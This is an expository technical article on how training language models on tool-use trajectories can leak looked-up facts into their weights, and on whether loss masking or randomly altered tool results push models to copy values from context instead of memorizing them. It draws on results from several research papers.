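# Training on altered tool results so that language models copy facts instead of memorizing them

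## How a tool result can end up in a model's weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and most of the facts it can state come from them. Many models can now also use tools such as search engines and databases to look up facts they haven't memorized, such as a date. Developers often teach this skill by training models on records of earlier tool use. These records include the facts that were looked up, so training can store those facts in the weights even though the developer meant them to stay in the tool. This unwanted storage is called leakage, and training on altered tool results is an attempt to prevent it.

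### Tokens, tools and two places for a fact

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A token that counts toward the loss is called a training target. An optimizer then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a model already trained on a large body of general text, using a much smaller set of chosen examples.

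A tool call is also text. In the formal definition from *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), the model writes a command between special markers, an outside program runs it, and the result is added to the model's context, which is the text the model can currently read. A trajectory is the full record of this work. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) defines it as a series of steps, each with reasoning, a tool action and its result, followed by the final answer.

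A fact in an answer can therefore come from the model's weights or from a passage it was given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) call the first parametric knowledge and the second contextual knowledge. They studied question answering over retrieved documents, but a tool result is contextual knowledge too. When the two kinds of knowledge disagree, there is a knowledge conflict. In their opening example, they edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered Germany.

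### One trajectory and its targets

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) includes a short trajectory in which a user asks when Kenny McRoy, an invented person, was born. The model writes that it will query the database, then writes a command to find his birth date. The database returns 19/05/1998. The model then answers in a full sentence that ends with the same date.

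The table marks the training targets according to *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for training search agents. The recipe trains the model on its own reasoning, tool calls and answer, and leaves the question and the tool's reply out of the loss, which is called loss masking.

| Part of the trajectory | Who writes it | Training target? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | User | No |
| The announcement and the lookup command | Model | Yes |
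| The returned date | Database | No |
| The answer, up to the date | Model | Yes |
| The date, repeated in the answer | Model | Yes |

The date appears twice, and only its first appearance is excluded from the loss. The second is a restated value, a piece of a tool result that the model repeats in its own words. The model is trained to predict it like any other word of the answer.

### How hard training pushes on the date

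That depends on how well the model already predicts the date. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the standard derivation in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. If z is the target token's score and p is the probability the model gives that token, the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). The optimizer moves against the slope, so it raises z in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the other tokens' scores by the same total amount.

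If the model has learned to copy and 19/05/1998 is in its context, it might give the next token of the date a probability of 0.99, which makes the push 0.01. If it has to guess instead and gives the right token a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, or 98 times as strong.

The difference is larger for a whole date. In the small models that Houliston and colleagues built, every character is a token, and a birth date is one of 16,800 possibilities. The total loss over the date's ten characters is ln 16,800, about 9.7, for a model that assigns equal probability to every date, and about 0.1 for a model that copies each character with probability 0.99.

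Real training data covers most of this range. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the average probability that models gave to their training answers before fine-tuning. It was 0.81 for one mathematics model on mathematical solutions, around 0.5 on medical reasoning, and around 0.01 on letter-art puzzles that pretraining had not covered. These averages are over all tokens, so a single name or date may have a probability far below the average for its sentence.

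The formula gives the size of the push on a score, but it doesn't show which weights will change. Training can raise the score by strengthening whatever mechanism copies values from the context, which is the skill the developer wants, or by associating the name Kenny McRoy with the string 19/05/1998, which is leakage. Either change lowers the loss while the date is in the context. Small pushes also add up, so training on a data set that repeats one value in thousands of trajectories could in principle store that value in the weights, even if each push is only 0.01.

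### Where leakage should be worst

If this account is right, leakage should be worst when the model has not yet learned to copy, and when the value it restates is missing from the visible context.

Houliston and colleagues trained very small models, of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, from random weights on invented biographies and gave them a database tool. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorized their particular database instead of learning to look facts up, and on a database of new facts they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Models trained on more facts learned the lookup and could use it on new databases. A model can also fail on a new database by writing a bad query, so the test doesn't cleanly measure leakage. Ordinary pretrained models, of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, got past the memorization stage quickly when given enough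 facts, learning the tool-call format in fewer than 20 training steps.

Once a model can copy from its context, training seems to store less of the visible text in the weights. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) reports that helpful material in the context sped up fine-tuning and did not seem to leak into the model's output probabilities. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with closely similar examples in the context led to less learning in the weights but also to more blind copying, which is a separate problem.

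Missing context is the more worrying case, because even a model that copies perfectly then has nothing to copy. In *RARE*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show why by splitting the loss on a worked answer into a part for knowledge k and a part for reasoning r. For a question x with no documents attached, the loss on the knowledge part is −log p(k | x), which they call a loss of remembering. With retrieved documents R(x) in the prompt, it becomes −log p(k | x, R(x)), which should be far smaller if retrieval is good. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical, legal and financial questions, and the loss on names and other entities in the answers fell as the prompt included more of the retrieved document. Entities are only a rough stand-in for knowledge, as they acknowledge, and a lower training loss does not directly measure what the weights kept.

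*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses the same effect deliberately. The method fine-tunes a model on questions paired with documents, but for a share of the questions it removes the document that contains the answer and leaves only irrelevant ones. The stated purpose is "compelling the model to memorize answers".

A set of agent trajectories can reproduce that arrangement by accident. A search may return the wrong page while the answer key has the right date. Retrieval quality affects memorization in question answering too. The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, may also cut old results to save space. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code trims old tool results and, near its context limit, replaces the history with a summary. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) applies a sliding window of five tool results while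 training a search agent. An answer that repeats a date from ten results back may then have no visible source, unless the model restated the date in between.

Whether dropped history causes leakage depends largely on how the developer splits trajectories into training examples. Suppose a model restates a date from a tool result at step 3 and deletes that result at step 10. If the developer trains only on the final, edited transcript, the example contains the restated date but not its source. *ContextPilot* (2026), a method for teaching agents to edit their own context, instead turns each intermediate state of the context into a separate training example, which should keep the date and its source in the same example.

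Summaries can also carry a value forward, though *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) warns that automatic ones can lose key information. Busch and colleagues tested whether models retained values that nobody could guess. They had an agent print a random identifier from a file, deleted the file, and asked for the identifier many turns later. The strong models they tried could nearly always still give it. If a summary had dropped the identifier and a developer had trained on the correct answer anyway, the model could not have found the string by reading or reasoning, so the optimizer could have lowered the loss only by storing it in the weights.

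Training with a search tool may change what a model can do without one. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of supplying target text, to teach a model when to search. Afterwards, the model answered a larger share of questions correctly without searching. The paper attributes this to better use of knowledge the model already had. Leakage of search results into the weights would produce the same rise, and so would a drop in needless searches, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

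### Why it matters where a fact sits

A model that has memorized last year's price or office-holder may repeat it even when the current answer is in its context, and Longpre and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer reading over recall. Facts are also far easier to correct in a database than in weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved specific facts out of the pretraining loss and into an external store of 54.6 million entries, where a person can inspect or edit them. On TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget chosen facts, their model forgot those facts without further training and kept the rest of its knowledge, while a method that changed the weights damaged facts it was supposed to leave alone. Deleting a fact from the database only works this well if the weights don't also store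 it.

Memorization is a more pressing problem when the tool results are private. A company might train a support agent on trajectories full of customer records and restrict access to the database but not to the weights. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which targeted fine-tuning made models more likely to leak sensitive information, and other work in which data memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized after later training on human feedback.

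A developer may also want to withhold a capability. If a model can give the details of a hazardous procedure only by consulting a restricted database, the developer can withhold them by denying access to the database. If the details leaked into the model's weights, the model could give them without the database, and revoking access afterwards would not stop it.

A simpler argument against memorizing facts is that a model's capacity is limited. Houliston and colleagues prove that the number of unrelated facts a model can hold grows only in proportion to its number of parameters. In their small models, each extra fact took about eight parameters. Fine-tuning pretrained models to memorize up to 50,000 facts also lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, with the largest drops in the smaller models. Training the same models to look the facts up left the scores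 almost unchanged.

Other researchers want the facts in the weights, an outcome some call leakage, and they have good reason. Each lookup takes time and money, as Houliston and colleagues grant, and a model that depends on a tool can't look anything up when the tool is down. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) rewrites retrieved documents and trains the model on them so that it need not search for the same thing twice. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), on image generation, counts it as progress when concepts that once required a search move into the generator's parameters.

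Zhao and colleagues take a middle position that seems a sensible default. General knowledge belongs in the weights, while specific facts can stay in the database. For example, knowing that a person has a mother who gave birth to them at some place and time helps a model across many subjects, but the name of Napoleon's mother and the exact date and town of his birth help almost nowhere else.

The proposed remedy for facts that should stay in the tool is to change the returned value during training and change the model's answer to match, an approach that borrows from the substitutions of Longpre and colleagues. The value can be replaced once, or with a new one each time the example comes up. Remembering the true value then no longer helps the model predict the target, so it has to read the tool result to answer correctly.

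## Loss masking and the copies it leaves in training

The simplest way to keep a looked-up fact out of the weights is to stop training the model to predict it. Loss masking does this without changing the data, so it makes sense to try it before altering tool results. However, the usual mask still leaves the model training on the fact wherever the text restates it. Several research groups have trained models with loss masking and then switched off the tool, which gives some idea of how much the weights still hold.

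### One sentence with two dates

Suppose a training text has tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and each token xₜ has a mask mₜ that is either 0 or 1. The masked loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If every mₜ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. Setting mₜ to 0 removes that token's term from the sum, so training no longer directly raises the token's probability at that position. The token stays in the text, and the model still reads it when predicting later tokens.

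Zhao and colleagues used this loss to pretrain Large Memory Language Models, or LMLMs (later renamed Limited Memory Language Models). They used a separate annotator model to insert database lookups into a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens, and they masked every value that the database returned. In one of their examples, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a lookup for his birth date, which returns August 15, 1769. The original sentence then resumes with the same date. The mask covers only the date from the database, so the date in the Wikipedia text remains a training target.

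It makes sense to leave the second date in because the model learns from it that the text after a lookup should agree with what the database returned. Once the model has learned this, each copy changes the weights only slightly, as the gradient calculation in the previous section showed. But an LMLM starts from random weights and can't copy at first, so the early copies change the weights a lot.

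A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether training on the copies makes a model memorize the values. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the invented author profiles of TOFU, the forgetting benchmark, and tracked the loss on the values that the database returned. This loss fell quickly with ordinary training, as the model learned to predict the database's reply before seeing it, but stayed high throughout with masking. The copies were training targets in both cases, so this is useful evidence that a model can learn to repeat values after a lookup without learning to produce them beforehand. The conditions were favourable, though, because the model had already practised lookups on annotated Wikipedia text and could presumably copy from the start. The test also measured the loss only where the database's reply appears, and a model might still state the same fact in answer to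 a plain question.

### What the weights held with the database off

For the pretrained LMLMs, Zhao and colleagues ran that broader check on two benchmarks. In T-REx, a model completes an unfinished factual statement, and its answer is correct if it appears among the first five words the model writes. FactScore splits a generated biography into single claims and reports the percentage that a trusted source supports. The ordinary models in the table have the same architecture as the LMLMs and were trained on the same Wikipedia text without lookups.

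| Model | T-REx, ordinary | T-REx, LMLM with database off | T-REx, LMLM with database on | FactScore, ordinary | FactScore, LMLM with database off | FactScore, LMLM with database on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-124M | 41.2 | 32.0 | 54.6 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA2-176M | 46.3 | 34.9 | 54.1 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT2-355M | 44.9 | 36.4 | 58.7 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 |
| LLaMA2-382M | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |

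Without the database, the largest model's T-REx score fell from 58.1 to 38.5, compared with 52.0 for ordinary training. Masking therefore reduced what the model could state from its weights, but the model still kept about three quarters of the ordinary score. The other three models kept between 75% and 81%.

Not all of that remainder is leakage. Some T-REx answers are easy to guess. In one item, the model must complete the statement that Jaideep Sahni is an Indian "actor", which it could do without having read about him. The annotator also missed some facts, which stayed in the text as ordinary training targets with no lookup before them. To separate guessing from memory, the table would have to include a model that had never seen these facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

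The FactScore results are less consistent. With the database off, GPT2-124M scored 14.9, compared with 10.7 for its ordinary counterpart, and LLaMA2-176M also scored slightly higher than its counterpart. These higher scores more likely reflect vaguer or safer claims than more facts stored in the weights. FactScore measures the share of claims that are correct, not the number of facts a model can state, so a model can score higher while holding fewer facts.

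*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same Cornell laboratory that follows the same pattern. The model emits a marker instead of writing out a query, and the software uses the model's internal state at that point to search a store of short text passages. The store built from Wikipedia holds about 240 million items, compared with about 145 million for an LMLM rebuilt for comparison, so the newer method moves more of the text out of training.

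They tested three versions with lookups blocked. The 360-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia scored 27.4 on T-REx without lookups, against 46.3 for ordinary training and 47.4 with lookups allowed. On TriviaQA it scored 6.0 without lookups, against 7.5 for ordinary training and 31.4 with lookups allowed. Its FactScore without lookups was 18.7, nearly double the 10.0 of ordinary training. The other two versions also beat their ordinary counterparts on FactScore but fell far behind them on T-REx, so FactScore is a poor guide to leakage. The three models kept 57% to 66% of the ordinary T-REx score, clearly less than the LMLMs kept, though the two papers used different architectures and training runs.

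A version also trained on general web text scored 9.2 on TriviaQA without lookups, about half the 18.6 of its ordinary counterpart.

### Is the copy still there?

The loss formula in Feldman and colleagues masks everything between the markers that open and close a fact. Each fact also seems to appear outside the markers, where it is a training target, like the second date in the Napoleon sentence but sometimes in different words. Their annotation rules ask for a reworded version of each fact, so that during training the model sees retrieved values that differ from the surrounding text. In their sample outputs, the model also repeats what it has retrieved. When the question is who wrote *Smoke*, the lookup returns Lisa Unger and the model then writes the name again.

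*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses a design in which the retrieved fact occurs only once. It fine-tunes Qwen models to write sentences with gaps that a knowledge base fills. In its example, the model writes "Elvis Presley won the", then a query for his awards, and the software inserts "Grammy Award" into the sentence. The inserted words are masked from the loss, and the sentence continues without repeating them.

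This removes the copy, but the model then never writes the value itself. That works for an encyclopedia sentence with a slot for a name or number, but not for an agent that has to compose an answer from a long web page, because the software can't determine which words of the page belong in which sentence.

Crespin and colleagues also made an exception to their rule in 10% of training lookups, where they replaced the result with a failure signal to teach the model to fall back on its parametric knowledge when the knowledge base has no answer. If the true value then follows in the text, these examples directly train the model to recall it. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a developer who wants private records to stay in the database would have to train the model to say that it has no answer.

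Their evidence about what the weights stored is indirect. They measured perplexity, a transformed average of the loss (lower is better), on test passages about new subjects. For the smallest model and a general knowledge base, perplexity was 7.09 with the knowledge base, 9.27 with an empty one, and 8.79 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. The first two figures include the loss from writing the queries, so the gap between 9.27 and 8.79 doesn't measure only the facts that the masked model failed to store.

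### Masking the search result and training on the document

Search engines return passages instead of single values. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and retrieved web passages into ordinary documents, then pretrained models of 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters on them, a method they call Search-Native Pretraining. They masked the loss on the retrieved passages but trained on the queries and the whole original document, including the text right after each search result.

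This trains copying if the retrieved passage contains the fact that comes next, and recall if it doesn't. They kept a search result if its word overlap with the next 260 characters of the document reached 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two passages on the same subject can reach that threshold without sharing the relevant date. The search result is then masked, and the model is trained to predict a date that doesn't appear anywhere in the preceding text.

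The mask alone changed little in their closed-book tests, where the models could not search. The table gives the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, averaged over eight question-answering benchmarks. The two right-hand columns show the same models after fine-tuning on conversations that include searches.

| Model | Ordinary pretraining | Search-Native Pretraining | Ordinary, after search fine-tuning | Search-Native, after search fine-tuning |
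|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, Wikipedia | 3.7 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 400M, web text | 11.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| 1.4B, web text | 15.2 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 8.1 |
| 3.3B, web text | 16.7 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 5.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the differences are small, and even these may have a cause other than the mask. Ponkshe and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, but much of the search models' share went to processing search results. The 3.3-billion-parameter search model therefore trained on 64.0 billion tokens of document text, counting repeats, while its ordinary counterpart trained on 99.8 billion. A model trained on less text should remember less of it, with or without a mask.

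The right-hand columns are probably not much stronger evidence that the facts stayed out of the weights. Fine-tuning the largest search model took 33 updates on about 35 million tokens, and its closed-book score fell from 14.6 to 5.0. So little training is unlikely to have erased two thirds of what the model could recall. More likely, the model became used to answering only after a search and did badly when it had to answer without one. The prompts also changed between the two tests, from four worked examples to none, but the ordinary model went through the same change and only fell from 16.7 to 15.4. A low closed-book score can therefore mean that a fact is in the weights but the model has stopped stating it. The same doubt applies to the LMLM results, since those models had rarely practised stating a fact without a lookup.

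A second test avoids this problem by measuring probabilities instead of answers. For each of 1,000 facts, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of a plausible false value from that of the true one. For Einstein's birth year, for example, the false value was 1889 and the true one 1879. A positive difference means the model favours the true value. They measured the difference with no evidence, with evidence supporting the true value, and with evidence edited to support the false one.

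When given no evidence after fine-tuning, the 3.3-billion-parameter search model favoured the true values by 0.30 and the ordinary model by 0.38. The margins of error are about 0.17 and 0.19, so the two results are indistinguishable. Results at the smaller sizes are just as close. On this measure, masking the search results left about as much information about the facts in the weights as ordinary training did. These facts came from training documents according to the paper's text, but were held out according to a table caption. If the caption is right, the test is weaker evidence about memorization.

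With false evidence, the search model moved further toward the false value, reaching −0.93, compared with −0.57 for the ordinary model. At 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were −1.47 and −0.82. The search models thus relied more on what they read, even though their weights seemed to hold about as much information as the ordinary models' weights. Pretraining with masked search results didn't produce this difference by itself; it appeared only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of model reacted to false evidence almost equally at the smaller sizes, and at the largest size the ordinary model moved further, to −1.00 compared with −0.75 for the search model.

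### When the answer is always in the result

One variant in the same paper nearly tests whether a model memorizes less when the source is visible. Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with summaries of the training documents, and these summaries contained the exact value each query asked for. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on this data and compared it with their standard version on documents neither model had seen.

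With the matching summaries, the new model predicted the documents better than the standard version did with its own search results (a perplexity of 5.03 against 7.44). Without any search results, its perplexity rose to 10.17, against 7.96 for the standard version and 7.57 for an ordinary model. This fits the argument from *RARE* that training puts less pressure on a model to memorize a fact when the source is visible. The test documents were new, though, so part of the rise may have come from the missing summaries disrupting the model's predictions generally.

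The model trained on perfect search results did worse than the standard version when it had to use real ones, answering 9.7% of open-domain questions correctly against 12.2%. Its average on general benchmarks was also lower, at 31.8 against 33.7. A model that has only seen search results containing the exact answer gets no practice with irrelevant or incomplete ones. Training on altered tool results will cause the same problem if every result contains the value the answer needs.

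### Masks in fine-tuning for search

Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same kind of mask in their search fine-tuning as the POINTS-Seeker recipe, leaving only the model's own text as a training target. They also moved each search to the start of its sentence, so that the model searches before making a claim instead of halfway through it. This should help with copying, because the result comes before every word of the claim. But a date that the sentence repeats from the result is still a target.

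Queries can also copy values from earlier tool results. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. The first search returns the director's name, and the second query has to include it. The model writes that query, so the name becomes a training target before the model begins its answer. In a long trajectory, the name may appear in several queries and in the reasoning between them, and masking the tool's replies leaves all of these copies in the loss.

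Queries can also leak facts in the other direction. If a model sees the whole document when it writes a query, the query may mention the fact it precedes or a later one. Ponkshe and colleagues guarded against this by showing their annotator only the text before each query. Feldman and colleagues told their annotator not to use later information, then checked 790 of its annotations and found 189 errors. Of those errors, 8.5% were questions that revealed a fact.

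### Masking the copy as well

The mask could also be set to 0 for the restated value. Both dates in the Napoleon sentence would then stay visible, but neither would be a target. This removes the most direct way for the date to enter the weights, but also the most direct training in copying. A model that starts from random weights might learn to query the database and then write any plausible date, because the loss would not penalize a date that disagreed with the reply.

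Training on copies seems to make models good at copying. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 answers from their largest-data model on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, and found 45 wrong. In 32 cases the lookup had returned the wrong thing, and in 12 the model had failed to look up the right attribute. In the one remaining case, a retrieved passage contained the correct answer and the model failed to use it.

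A developer who starts from a pretrained model may be able to skip most of this training, because the model can already copy. A sensible compromise would be to train on copies of public or invented values and mask copies of values from private records. The model could then learn to copy from values that do no harm if they leak. I know of no reason why this would fail in principle, but finding all the copies is hard in practice.

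A text search easily finds exact repeats but not rewordings, which even simple models produce. In sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura from Zhao and colleagues, the database returned "January 27, 1997" and the larger model wrote "27th January 1997". The smaller model looked up his current team, received "Japan national team", and wrote "Japan's senior squad". Masking only exact matches of the returned strings would miss both rewordings.

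In another sample, the larger model looked up the year Itakura joined a club, but the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model then wrote 2013, which was not in the tool result and came either from its weights or from a guess. If a training example had the same mismatch, the year would be an ordinary target, and comparing it with the tool result would not show that it should be masked.

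A trained annotator could find rewordings by their meaning. The one that Feldman and colleagues built to mark facts in Wikipedia missed only 19 of 723 in their check. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the same miss rate across all of Wikipedia would leave several million facts in the training text. The annotator also marked about 1.3 times as much text as the more capable model used to train it, so some of the masked text would be material the language model should learn from.

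Conclusions drawn from a value are harder still to mask. After looking up Napoleon's birth date, a model might write that he was 51 when he died in May 1821. That sentence doesn't state the birth date, but it narrows the year to 1769 or 1770. A support agent that reads a customer's balance might write that the account is overdrawn and offer to waive a fee. That reply repeats no number, but it still contains private information about the customer.

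Sentences that draw conclusions from a tool result may also change the weights more than copies do. Working out an age takes arithmetic, and deciding whether to waive a fee takes judgement, so the model is likely to give the right words a lower probability than it gives to a copied date. Training can then reduce the loss on those words by more, either by improving the calculation or by associating the conclusion with the person's name. A developer could prevent this by also masking the reasoning and the final answer, but the purpose of training on the trajectory is to teach the model to produce them.

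## Why varying a value teaches copying rather than recall

With altered tool results, developers don't have to search for copied facts as they do with loss masking, because the copies can stay in the loss. Suppose that each time Kenny McRoy's trajectory comes up in training, a developer gives him a new random birth date in both the database's reply and the model's answer. Copying the current date then helps the model much more than remembering one from an earlier pass.

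### The lowest loss that recall can reach

Take two idealized models. One sees only the question and has to recall the date, while the other copies the date from the tool result and ignores anything it remembers. If the developer uses value v in a share p(v) of the examples, the recalling model does best by giving each value exactly that probability. Its average loss is then the entropy of the values:

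H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

H is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Training can't reduce the recalling model's loss below H, but a perfect copier has zero loss no matter how the developer picks the values. The table gives H for 100 candidate dates.

| How the developer picks the date | Lowest loss for recall, in nats | Probability recall gives the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true date | 0 | 1 |
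| Always the same false date | 0 | 0 |
| True date in 80% of examples, otherwise one of the 99 others | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| True date in 50% of examples, otherwise one of the 99 others | 2.99 | 0.50 |
| Even draw from all 100 dates | 4.61 | 0.01 |

In the 80% mixture, the true date contributes −0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.18 nats, to the best recalling model's expected loss, and the 99 other dates contribute 1.24 in total. Copying therefore beats recall by a substantial 1.42 nats. But the best recalling model still gives the true date about 400 times the probability of any other date, so it would state the true date if asked without the tool. Only the even draw, in which all 100 dates are equally likely, both rewards copying and makes the true date unlearnable.

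If the developer leaves the true date out of the draw, a model could learn which date never comes up. With 100 candidates this would lower its loss by only 0.01 nats, but with two the effect is much larger. If a customer's account is either open or closed and the developer always flips the status, the false value is constant and reveals the true one.

Real models copy imperfectly, so facts can still leak into the weights when the data is unaltered. A model that gives the right date a probability of 0.95 by copying has a loss of about 0.05. On unaltered data, the optimizer can remove the remaining loss by storing the true date. With an even draw, storing the date doesn't help, so only better copying lowers the loss. In the 80% mixture, a stored date can still help in the four fifths of examples where it matches the tool result. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a related finding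 by Goyal and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on many answers the model already knows makes it rely more on its weights.

### Memorizing a false value

If a developer replaces 19/05/1998 with one false date and trains on the edited trajectory for several passes, the model can simply memorize the false date. Reusing five altered versions is better, but a model can still reduce its loss to ln 5, or about 1.61, through recall alone. The loss can fall further if another detail, such as a reworded question, identifies the version.

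Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared consistent and random falsehoods by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured how much of the probability went to the correct solution rather than to any of the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the training frequencies would score 50%.

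When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, a model with 86 million parameters scored 48.8%, so it learned the false solutions about as readily as the true ones. When the errors were random, it scored 59.0%. Smaller models did not prefer the correct solution on this data, partly because they spread probability over solutions that had never occurred.

In a further experiment, the errors looked varied, but one digit of the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the answer. A model with 474 million parameters could learn this pattern, and it scored 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. The correct solution still received 65.1% of the combined probability of the correct solution and the false one in the data. Krestnikov also warns that the lower score could reflect less confidence in the correct solution, without a shift toward the false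 one. These models had no tool result to copy from, so the experiment tests what models can learn to recall but not how recall competes with copying.

It still suggests that false values must be unpredictable, which variety alone doesn't ensure. If a developer moves every birth date forward by ten years, each person gets a different false date, but a model can predict all of them by recalling the true date and adding ten. The training then rewards the recall that the developer wanted to avoid. Replacing France with Japan throughout a data set has the same weakness. Krestnikov tried this kind of substitution on Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance.

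### Two predictors and a gate

Entropy limits what an ideal model could achieve, but it doesn't determine which mechanism a model will learn in training. Researchers study this as a competition between in-context learning (here, mostly copying) and in-weights learning (recall).

Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, copy largely through induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets one position in a text read from earlier positions. When A is followed by B in a text, a head in an early layer marks B's position as coming after A. If A appears again, an induction head in a later layer finds that mark and copies B. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked copying in a 162-million-parameter model as it trained on ordinary text. The loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy did not jump until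 about 15 billion.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe the contest with a simple formula. For an input x that includes both the context and the question, the model predicts

f(x) = α(x) g(x) + (1 − α(x)) h(x)

The predictor g is a lookup table that uses only the question, the predictor h uses only the answers visible in the context, and α is a gate between 0 and 1. Ordinary training methods can provably move the gate toward whichever predictor has the lower error on each input.

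The error of recall, g, cannot fall below the entropy H. For a question with C possible answers seen N times, a standard estimator comes within roughly (C − 1)/2 × ln N / N of that minimum, which is about 0.03 nats for 10 answers seen 1,000 times. The error of copying, h, also has a minimum, because irrelevant answers in the context make copying less certain. With a fixed value, recall keeps improving with repetition until its error is lower than that of copying. When the value is drawn uniformly from 100 dates, the error of recall stays at 4.61 nats or above, and copying would have to be very poor to do worse.

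Their experiments with two-layer transformers mostly followed this account. Copying appeared early and faded as the data grew, and it lasted longer for rare classes, which take longer to memorize. In one test, the models showed little in-context learning when 0.1% of labels were randomly changed, but with 10% changed they used the context until recall caught up. The theory only loosely matches training on altered tool results, because in it the context label and target label are drawn separately, whereas a developer would change both together.

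One of their results doesn't fit this account. On very noisy images of handwritten characters, a model trained to recall never reached a lower error than one trained to use the context, but the transformer trained on both kinds of example still lost its in-context ability. A lower achievable loss for copying is therefore a good reason to expect a model to copy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

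Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned a real language model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1, on eight questions about where someone lives, without any context. One was "Where does Kaitlyn live?", with the answer Kingston. Then they preceded each question with a sentence that contradicted the answer, saying that the person lives in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned model answered Kingston for Kaitlyn, and for the invented person Trrrrqe it gave the invented city it had memorized. It still copied for several other names, but the memorized answers had become more likely. Eight facts are far too few to measure how common this is, but they show that memorizing a fact can displace copying in a pretrained model.

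### How much training copying receives

A 2026 theorem gives a more exact account of partial mixtures. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, consider pairs of tokens, such as a name and its usual partner, and a model that must predict the second token from an earlier copy in the context. A share r of the examples uses rare tokens that never occur twice. In a share v of the others, the usual partner has been swapped for a different one. Once the model has learned to recall the usual partners, the gradient for copying shrinks to the fraction

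r + (1 − r)v

of what it would be without recall. The reason is that recall already solves the remaining examples, so their loss is near zero and they have nothing left to teach.

If every fact is common and the developer alters 20% of examples, the gradient for copying is 20% of its normal size. With no alteration, it is almost zero. If half the facts are too rare to memorize, the gradient is 50% of normal without alteration and 60% with it. Altering results should therefore make the most difference for facts the model already knows, and much less for obscure records that each appear once. Musat and colleagues also prove that, in a long context, repeating the relevant pair b times multiplies the gradient for copying by about b. A tool result that contains the date twice may therefore teach copying faster than one that contains it once.

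In their model, recall develops first and holds copying back. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse order. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people learned to copy from the context before it learned to recall the facts. Each training document described three people in two paragraphs each, so every fact appeared twice in different words.

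The difference probably comes from how much there is to memorize. All the common pairs in the theorem are statistically alike, and the model can learn to recall them by strengthening one direction in its weights. Kim and colleagues' model had to store four separate facts about each of 50,000 people. A pretrained model being fine-tuned on private customer records resembles theirs, since it can already copy and knows none of the records. When it is fine-tuned on facts about famous people, it is closer to the model in the theorem.

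Their model eventually learned both to copy facts and to recall them, so having the source in context didn't stop it from memorizing. But the first mention of each fact was also a training target, and the model could only predict that mention by recall. Loss masking removes that target when the first mention is in a tool result. When the context contradicted its memory, the model followed the context, even for facts it recalled with confidence.

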